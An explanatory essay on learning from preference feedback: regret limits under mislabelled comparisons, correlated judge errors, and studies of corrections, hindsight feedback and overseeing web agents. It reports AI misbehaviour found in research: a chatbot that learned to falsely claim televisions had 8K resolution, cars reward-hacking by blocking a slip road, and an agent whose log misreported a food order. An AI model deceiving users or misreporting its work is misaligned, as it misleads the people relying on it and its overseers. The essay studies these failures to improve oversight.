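They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of these two terms. With 10,000 episodes and 4 sources, the first term is 50, so the two terms are equal when ω is 50. Increasing the number of sources to 100 lowers the first term to 10 but leaves the second at 50.

A fixed budget of 50 matters less as training continues, because the agent spreads it over more episodes. But a misunderstanding worth 0.05 per episode adds up to 500 over 10,000 episodes and 50,000 over a million.

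| Episodes | Sources | ω | √(K/M) | Limit on total regret | Limit per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 500 | 50 | 550 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 10 | 510 | 0.051 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 50,000 | 100 | 50,100 | 0.050 |

When the misunderstanding is constant, going from 4 sources to 100 raises the number of labels from 40,000 to a million but lowers the limit by only 7%. The limit per episode never falls below 0.05, however long training lasts.

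An error of 0.05 is easy to make. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model will make it if they misjudge one of two equally good runs by 0.2 points. Asha's error on the gate clip is 0.61, so her average error would be 0.05 if a pair like that came up about once in twelve episodes.

The formula √(K/M) + ω applies when the learner already knows the transition probabilities. If it has to learn them, Shi and colleagues add a term that grows with √K and does not depend on M. Even if a hundred people judge the same delivery, the robot has still tried the gate only once. With 10,000 episodes this term is about 100, again ignoring constants, so it can exceed the entire saving from extra labellers.

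### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof of the lower bound uses two kinds of problem, each with a single decision per episode.

In one case, the sources are perfect apart from their slips. One action beats the reference run with probability ½ + Δ, where Δ is small, and every other action does so with probability ½. Detecting this advantage takes about 1/Δ² labels. The agent gets KM labels, so it can't reliably detect an advantage smaller than about 1/√(KM). If Δ is about that size, the agent misses the better action in a constant fraction of the episodes and loses about K/√(KM), which is √(K/M). With 10,000 episodes and 4 sources, the detection threshold is about 0.005 and the loss is about 50.

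The other problem produces the ω term. Suppose the robot has two routes, one of which leaves parcels slightly damp. The ideal oracle would prefer a run on the dry route to the reference run with probability 0.55, and a run on the damp route with probability 0.5. But no labeller notices the damp, so they all use a probability of 0.5 for both routes. Their probability differs from the oracle's by 0.05 when the robot takes the dry route and by 0 when it takes the damp one, so their total deviation over 10,000 episodes is at most 500.

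The labels are coin tosses whichever route is damp, so the agent can't learn which route is better. Averaged over the two possibilities, it chooses wrongly half the time and loses 0.05 × 5,000 = 250, or half the budget. Having a million labellers in each episode wouldn't help, because their labels would all be coin tosses too.

### How a few bad labels can trap an agent

A learner can do much worse than these limits if it pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which such a learner's regret is about the smaller of ω√K and K. With K = 10,000 episodes and a budget of ω = 50, the regret is about 5,000, half the maximum possible.

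Their proof doesn't construct the high-loss case. It relies on earlier work on "bandit" problems, in which the agent makes one choice per round, including *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). But where He and colleagues explain this figure, they derive it as an upper bound on the loss, which doesn't show that any agent loses that much.

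A simple example can confirm the danger. Suppose the gate never shuts, so that a canal run returns 4 and a road run returns 3, and the reference run always takes the road. The ideal oracle prefers a canal run to the reference 73% of the time and a road run 50% of the time. There are 4 sources and 10,000 episodes. The robot rates each route by its share of the votes so far plus a margin for random errors, √(ln K / N), where N is the number of labels on that route, and always takes the route with the higher rating.

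Now suppose the labelling tool reverses every answer until the robot has made 80 canal runs. This uses a budget of 37, since the canal's vote share is 27% instead of 73% and the road's is still 50%. The canal's rating soon drops to about that of the road, whose rating almost never falls below 0.5. The robot takes the canal only about 40 times in 10,000 episodes, so it never makes the 40 or so more runs that would end the fault, and it loses about 2,300 in total.

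The robot can allow for the fault by widening its margin. A total deviation of 37 can shift a route's average by at most 37/n after n runs. If the robot adds 37/n to each route's rating, it keeps trying the canal long enough to receive correct labels. It takes the road only about 250 times, and its regret falls to about 60.

### Weighting the comparisons

A wider margin is enough when there are only two routes, but it works less well when the learner estimates the value of features that many runs share. A wrong label on an unfamiliar run can shift those estimates by almost the full size of the error, because few other observations constrain them. According to He and colleagues, earlier methods widened the margin throughout training by an amount proportional to C, the total corruption. This multiplied the agent's usual loss, which grows with √K, and produced the C√K term.

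He and colleagues give each observation a weight of

min(1, α/u)

where u is the learner's uncertainty about that choice before it sees the answer, and α is a threshold. No answer can then shift the estimates by more than α times its own error, so all the errors together can shift them by at most αC. If α is about 1/C, that total stays constant and the margin doesn't need to grow with C. The learner pays by learning more slowly from unfamiliar choices, which adds a loss proportional to C instead of multiplying the loss by it.

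Shi and colleagues adapt this idea to comparisons. The weight on a pair of runs depends on how much the reward functions that are still plausible differ on that pair, relative to how much they differ on earlier pairs. This limits the influence of every label while the learner has little other evidence. It doesn't pick out bad labellers, because all M labels on a pair get the same weight. Wrong labels also affect which policies the agent runs, and therefore which parts of the environment it sees, so the algorithm weights its transition data similarly.

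To set the weights, the learner needs an upper limit on ω. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a practical default for the simplest case. With 10,000 episodes, that allows a total deviation of 50 with 4 sources but only 10 with 100 sources, or 0.001 per episode. So a developer who hired more labellers and kept the default would be less protected against a misunderstanding the labellers all share.

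The developer cannot infer ω from the labels either. The labels about the damp route would look just as random if the two routes were equally good and every labeller were right. The developer needs another source of information about how wrong the labellers might be.

### Do real labellers err like this?

These bounds cover the worst pattern of errors that fits the budget, and real errors may do less harm. Suppose a labeller thinks a prompt delivery is 3 points better than a late one, when the true difference is 1 point. She prefers the prompt one 95% of the time instead of 73%, which adds up to a deviation of about 2,200 over 10,000 episodes, even though she still ranks the two deliveries correctly.

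Different labellers' errors may also cancel. If half the labellers overstate a preference by 0.05 in every episode and the other half understate it by 0.05, each has a total deviation of 500, but their average has none. Shi and colleagues prove only that averaging cannot take the total deviation above ω. In the worst case, all the labellers deviate in the same direction and averaging does not reduce the total deviation.

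The model can be too optimistic in another respect. For ω to stay small as K grows, the average error must shrink, but nothing makes Asha's belief about the bell fade. The budget must also hold for every sequence of policies, including one that takes the robot to the shut gate every time. Her ω is therefore at least 0.61K, or 6,100 in 10,000 episodes, even if the robot rarely goes there. A small budget suits a temporary fault, such as the reversed labelling tool, better than a mistaken belief.

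Much depends on how far labellers share their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors over 1,000 items, and then converted the average correlation ρ into a number of independent votes:

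k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges. The average of k correlated votes is as variable as the average of this many independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them.

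Similar errors appear in preference data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten language-model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed fully explained their shared error. In one test, the judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. Treating the votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance, but treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52.

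Kohli reports higher figures for human annotators, from 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes depending on the dataset. But Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most of 100 annotators chose, so a misunderstanding that most people share would count as correct. Agreement has this weakness whenever it is used as evidence that a label is right. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, addresses this by considering both the possibility that the label is right and the possibility that the judges share a lasting bias when they agree. It updates its estimate of how likely each is as new judgments arrive.

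### Care and knowledge

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use a model that separates a rater's slips from her misunderstandings. The return of a run is a weighted sum of its features, such as how long it took and how much noise it made. The true weights are θ, but the rater judges by her own weights, ϑ. These come from a normal distribution centred on the true weights, with a standard deviation of 1/λ. She prefers run τ₀ to run τ₁ with probability

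σ( β × [ g(τ₀) − g(τ₁) ] )

where g is a run's return under her own weights and σ is the logistic curve.

The parameter β measures how carefully the labeller answers. At β = 0 she answers at random, and as β grows she more consistently chooses the option she herself prefers. The parameter λ measures how much she knows, and as it grows her weights approach the true ones.

Suppose two runs differ by one unit of a single feature whose true weight is 1. If λ is 1, about one rater in six gives that feature a negative weight and so prefers the worse run. A rater whose weight is −0.5 picks the better run 38% of the time when β is 1 and 0.7% of the time when β is 10, so greater care makes her labels more consistent but also more often wrong.

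Repeated questions can reveal this rater's weight, but not how far it is from the true one. Say the learner starts with a guess about the true weight that has a standard deviation of 1. After unlimited labels from one rater, the remaining standard deviation is

1 / √(1 + λ²)

which is 0.71 when λ is 1 and 0.10 when λ is 10. The value of β affects how many labels the learner needs to get there, but does not lower this floor.

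A hundred raters with a λ of 1 would also bring the remaining standard deviation down to 0.10. More labellers help in this model because their misunderstandings are independent and centred on the truth. In the worst case that Shi and colleagues consider, all labellers share the same misunderstanding. Real panels probably fall between these two cases.

The algorithm that Agnihotri and colleagues propose estimates the rater's weights and the true weights separately, and penalises the distance between them by (λ²/2) × ‖θ − ϑ‖². It treats the rater's preferences as almost fully reliable when λ is high, and relies more on its initial guess when λ is low. They tested it on two small simulated control tasks, where the agent started with comparisons the rater had already labelled and then collected more. The final policy's shortfall fell substantially when either β or λ rose. It also fell when the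 initial dataset was larger, even with a moderately careful rater.

The theoretical bound is less reliable than these simulations. The published formula for the rater's error rate has a reversed sign, so it gives less knowledgeable raters a lower error rate. The preceding line of the proof implies the opposite. The proof also counts a label as an error only if it contradicts the rater's own scores, so a careful rater with badly mistaken weights is counted as making almost no errors.

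A developer can estimate β from how consistently a rater answers. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that λ is "not quite 'estimable'", because one rater in one environment provides only a single draw of the weights. They argue that an exact value isn't necessary, since their algorithm still beat two older ones when they gave it the wrong λ. But the true λ in that test was 1,000, so the rater's weights were almost perfect. The test therefore covered underrating an expert, but not the more dangerous mistake of treating a misinformed rater as an expert.

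## Which kinds of feedback ask only for what the oracle knows

A developer who can't measure how misinformed a labeller is can still choose what to ask her. Comparing two finished deliveries requires knowing only the owner's preferences, while naming the best turn at the depot also requires knowing about the gate and the robot. Most forms of feedback fall between these two, and labels that give more information about a single action usually require more knowledge.

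| Form of feedback | What the oracle must know besides its own preferences | What the agent learns about a single action | Where the error reappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing whole runs | Nothing that the runs do not show | Little from any one label | In luck, and in working out which action mattered |
| Comparing short segments | What is likely to happen after each segment | More, because fewer actions share the label | In the guess about the rest of the run |
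| Rating in real time | What to expect of the agent at this stage | A score for its last few actions | In standards that change during training |
| Labelling each step | The state, the likely consequences and what the agent will do next | Whether the action was a mistake | In beliefs about the consequences |
| Correcting an action | A better action in the current state | What to do there, and what not to do | In wrong corrections, and in right ones applied to the wrong states |
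| Judging after simulated consequences | Nothing that the simulation does not show | How one choice turned out | In the simulator, and in luck |

### Whole runs and short segments

A comparison of two whole runs gives the agent one bit of information about everything it did. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trained agents on several simulated tasks, including giving insulin to a diabetes patient over 5,760 steps. A label shows which of two such runs went better, but not which doses made the difference. Working that out is the *credit assignment* problem, which the researchers suspect caused the noise in their results. Comparing shorter segments makes credit assignment easier, but the labeller then has to guess what happens after the segment ends, as Asha did when she expected the gate to open.

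Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole runs anyway, because they were simulating the labels and wanted them to resemble human ones. The van-driving study found that regret describes people's choices between segments better than summed reward does. But calculating regret requires the optimal action values, which take a great deal of computation in simulations this complex. Whole runs avoid this problem if both end in the same state. The labeller then doesn't have to guess what would happen next, so total reward is a reasonable stand-in for her judgement.

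This argument about how to simulate people doesn't show how well people compare whole runs. No human judged a run in these experiments, and someone comparing two patients over 5,760 steps might well overlook the doses that mattered. Total reward and regret can also rank whole runs differently when luck affects the outcome, as when a canal run reaches a shut gate.

A learner can assign credit more easily if it starts with a rough reward function. In another of their tasks, the designer rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of all traffic, and the cars learn to block a slip road so that nobody else can join the motorway. A labeller compares runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, which imitates a few demonstrations of ordinary driving. If the labeller prefers an ordinary run that the designer's function scores lower, the learner could fit this label by raising that run's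 score or lowering the other's. It favours lowering, because a faulty reward function usually overrates something. Where the label agrees with the designer's function, the learner is designed to leave the scores unchanged.

Within the allowed number of labels, this method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward function from scratch, on all four tasks. The designer's function supplies much of the detail about single actions that the labels lack. The method still needs the compared runs to expose that function's mistakes.

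### Ratings in real time

A person who rates an agent while it acts is responding to the last few things it did, so the learner has fewer actions to credit or blame for each rating. But the rater needs some standard to judge by, and that standard can change. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) examined ratings from 50 people who had watched agents learn three video games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person rated continuously on a scale from −1 to 1, for five minutes in bowling and ten in each of the other games.

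Ji and Chen found that the same person often gave very different ratings to clips that looked almost identical but came at least 100 steps apart. They think people reward exploration early in training and penalise it later, once they expect the agent to head for its goal. They show plots and example clips but don't measure how inconsistent the ratings were, and the pattern was less clear in bowling. Each clip also lasted only three frames, so two similar clips could have followed different events.

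A person's ratings can change without being mistaken. People who judge each action against the agent's current policy will stop praising a good action once the agent takes it routinely. Their ratings are contradictory if treated as rewards, but the change is expected if they are treated as advantages. Ji and Chen's data fit both this explanation and rater error.

To fix this, they compare each rating only with others from the same five-second window. The ten ratings in each window make 45 pairs, and two ratings count as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. The learner then fits a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

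For example, suppose someone rates exploring at 0.6 and standing still at 0.3 early in training. Later, she rates heading for the treasure at 0.4 and exploring at −0.2. A learner that averages the scores gives exploring 0.2 and standing still 0.3, so it ranks standing still higher. A learner that compares ratings within each period correctly ranks heading for the treasure first, exploring second and standing still last.

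Ji and Chen tested this by letting the agents continue training with the learned reward models after the humans had left. With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the comparisons worked better in all three games than an earlier method that predicts the ratings directly. With ratings from all 50 people, they worked slightly worse in the treasure hunt. The best results came from fitting a separate reward model to each person's ratings and letting all the models vote on each pair of clips. Agents trained this way beat agents trained with an expert's hand-written reward in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek.

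Voting reduces the effect of one person's lapses or unusual standards, but not the effect of a belief that most raters share. With the windows, raters also compare successive moments of the same run, so a rater who is pleased to see the treasure come into view may give the later clip a higher score regardless of what the agent did in it.

### Correcting an action and extending the correction

Someone who takes the wheel from a learner driver specifies an action, so she needs to know as much as the most knowledgeable kind of oracle. She is most likely to know enough when the danger is only a second away. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tries to learn more from each correction by applying it to states the agent has not yet reached.

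Before the agent acts, their system displays where the car would go over the next ten steps, or one second, if the agent kept repeating its proposed action. If the person foresees a crash, she takes control for those ten steps. With the display, she doesn't have to guess what the agent will do, but the predicted path is based on the assumption that the agent will repeat its action.

Suppose the car is drifting towards a barrier on its right and the person steers left. The algorithm records that she prefers steering left over the agent's action in the current state. It then records the same preference for each of the first L predicted states, in which the car would be closer to the barrier. She never says what she would do in those states, and the car may never reach them.

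The agent learns from these records in two ways. It imitates the person in the states where she took over. It also adjusts its policy π to reduce the following loss for each stored preference:

−log σ( β × [ log π(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s) ] )

Here a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the agent's rejected action, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the policy makes the person's action more likely relative to the rejected one.

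Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the agent's value can fall short of the person's. It depends on three errors:

J(person) − J(agent) = O( √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist )

The *optimisation error*, ε, is how much worse the trained policy fits the stored preferences than the person's own policy does. The *preference error*, δ_pref, is the mismatch between the stored pairs of actions and the pairs that the person and the agent would really choose in those states. The *distribution shift*, δ_dist, is the mismatch between the states in the stored preferences and the states that the trained agent visits:

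δ_dist = ½ Σ | d_agent(s) − d_stored(s) |

where each d is the share of visits or records that belong to state s. This distance is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The preference error uses the same kind of distance for pairs of actions, averaged over the stored states. The theorem also requires β to be small and limits how much actions in the same state can differ in value and probability.

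Choosing L means trading the preference error against the distribution shift. If L is small, the agent gets little training on the dangerous states it is likely to enter when nobody intervenes. If L is large, the correction may no longer be right. For example, steering left still helps when the car is slightly closer to the barrier, but a second later only braking may help. Because of the square root, a small preference error can add more to the limit than a distribution shift of the same size. If ε is 0 and constants are ignored, a preference error of 0.01 adds 0.1, while a distribution shift of 0.01 adds only 0.01.

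In a driving simulator, the agent learned most efficiently when L was 4, or 0.4 seconds. Increasing L from 2 to 4 raised the agent's success rate, but extending the correction further eventually lowered it. The best value depends on the task, and Cai and colleagues used 6 for a robot arm that fits a metal ring over a peg.

The agent completed 76% of its test drives after 10,000 steps of training with corrections from real human drivers, who controlled 2,900 of those steps. The best alternative completed 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control. The human driver completed 95%, and an agent that only copied 20,000 steps of human driving completed none.

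Cai and colleagues repeated the driving experiment with a trained neural network in place of the person, which let them test parts of the method separately.

| What the agent learned from | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating corrections and learning the extended preferences | 81% |
| Imitating corrections only where they occurred | 42% |
| Imitating corrections in the predicted states | 36% |
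| Learning the extended preferences without imitation | 4% |

Imitating a correction in the predicted states worked slightly worse than not extending it to them. Storing the correction as a preference in those states worked much better, probably because a preference only has to be right about which of two actions is better. For example, steering left can be better than continuing towards a barrier even in a state where some third action would be best.

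The method also worked with imperfect predictions. When the predictions came from a simple physical model in which all other traffic stood still, the success rate was 78%. When Cai and colleagues added random errors of up to a quarter of the size of the predicted state, the method still beat the alternatives in driving and in a table-wiping task. In the ring task, it beat them only with errors of up to an eighth.

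None of this protects the agent from wrong corrections. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best action, and their theorem compares the agent with the expert's policy, not with the best policy. If the delivery robot's owner always sent it by road because she thought the gate was permanently shut, all three errors could be zero and the robot would still never use the canal. Corrections are therefore better suited to keeping a car from hitting a barrier than to choosing a route whose consequences come much later. Cai and colleagues also ran all their tests in simulation.

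### Judging after the consequences

Developers can also show people the consequences before asking for a judgement, which is especially useful when the agent can influence what people expect. For example, a shopper who asks a chatbot about a television may know only what the chatbot tells her. If she rates the conversation before the television arrives, training can reward the chatbot for raising her expectations.

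*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to value such a conversation. Its *foresight value* is the person's expected utility according to her own beliefs when the conversation ends. Its *hindsight value* is her expected utility according to a simulator that predicts what will happen after she acts. The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so a chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by changing what she decides to do, not merely by telling her something false about the product.

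They tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature had a utility of −1. Buying a suitable product had a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one had a utility of 1.

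When the chatbot trained on immediate feedback from simulated customers, their satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. For instance, the chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had the required 8K resolution when neither did. When the customers found out how their purchases had turned out before giving feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, and half used each version. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and buyers could return the item.

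| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned the outcome, so their first ratings would not have revealed which chatbot was misleading them. The study tested the trained chatbots on people, but a language model supplied the training preferences, so the study doesn't show whether hindsight labels from people would work equally well.

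Customers who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot talks a customer out of a good purchase, she may never find out, and her hindsight rating will be no better informed than her first.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says. This independence removes an incentive to deceive, but it doesn't make the simulated outcomes accurate. Suppose the delivery robot's gate is shut one day in five, but the simulator shuts it on half of all days. A judge who averaged many simulated runs would wrongly prefer the road, and more runs would only make her more certain.

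The shopping simulator's task was easier because it only had to establish whether the chosen product met the customer's requirements. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with many stages may need a more elaborate simulation. Even a perfect simulator can mislead a judge who sees only one outcome of each choice, as with the safe and risky actions, so she may need to see larger batches of outcomes.

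### Judging language-model agents on long tasks

A language model that browses websites or manages bookings for someone may take dozens of steps before it reports back. Judging its result is different from judging its actions. The canal path is the delivery robot's best choice even on a day when the gate turns out to be shut. Conversely, an agent may correct a customer's booking without asking for the permission it needed.

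In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, annotators check whether the incorrect details have been fixed by the end. In separate questions about the agent's actions, they check whether it explained its error before correcting it and whether the user agreed to the change. They judge each action by the information and rules the agent had at the time, and answer "unsure" if the record doesn't contain enough to decide. Two of the researchers answered six such questions about ten conversations and agreed on all 60 answers. The sample was tiny and they had helped create the benchmark, but their agreement suggests that narrow questions about a complete record can leave little room for dispute.

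People can also agree well about results when they have clear criteria. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI used a rubric to judge runs by three computer-use agents. Two independent annotators gave the same answer about whether the agent had completed the task for 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. Their kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

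Annotators seem to agree less about individual steps. Trained annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had to give evidence for every step they marked as an error, and their kappa was only 0.54. *TRAJDEBUG* counted a step as an error only if all three annotators marked it, so it treated disputed errors as correct steps. The two studies used different runs and different versions of kappa, so their figures are not directly comparable. But lower agreement about steps makes sense, because judging a step wrong often means working out what the agent should have done instead.

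Agreement can't show whether the annotators were right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy in three small studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed the estimate, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

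In the second study, people judged finished answers with the help of different summaries. They correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks and only two wrong answers, so these differences are only suggestive. The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but they had missed the step that went wrong.

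Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the checklist with the agent's full record and compared this new interface with the record alone. People judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface and 73% without it. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and that the whole difference came from two correct answers they rejected when using the record alone. The new interface helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

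The checklist may have raised participants' confidence because it repeated the agent's own account. The researchers wrote it by hand, but if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, they gave that requirement a green tick. An AI-written summary could pass on the same mistakes if it relied on the agent's account. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. They might catch fewer errors in everyday use, since several said they wouldn't make that much effort.

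AI assistance looks more useful when the assistant has the right answer. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, used the coding agent Codex to sort another agent's errors into categories. People who couldn't see Codex's labels chose the same category for 81.5% of 200 errors. In a separate check of another 200, people agreed with 89% of its labels. But Codex had the reference solution and information on which answers were wrong, and someone overseeing a new task usually has neither.

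People may not even have settled preferences about the result. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. One participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided five was probably good enough. Others added dishes to their food orders once they had seen the menu. In such cases, the person's final judgement may reflect a goal she didn't have when the agent began.
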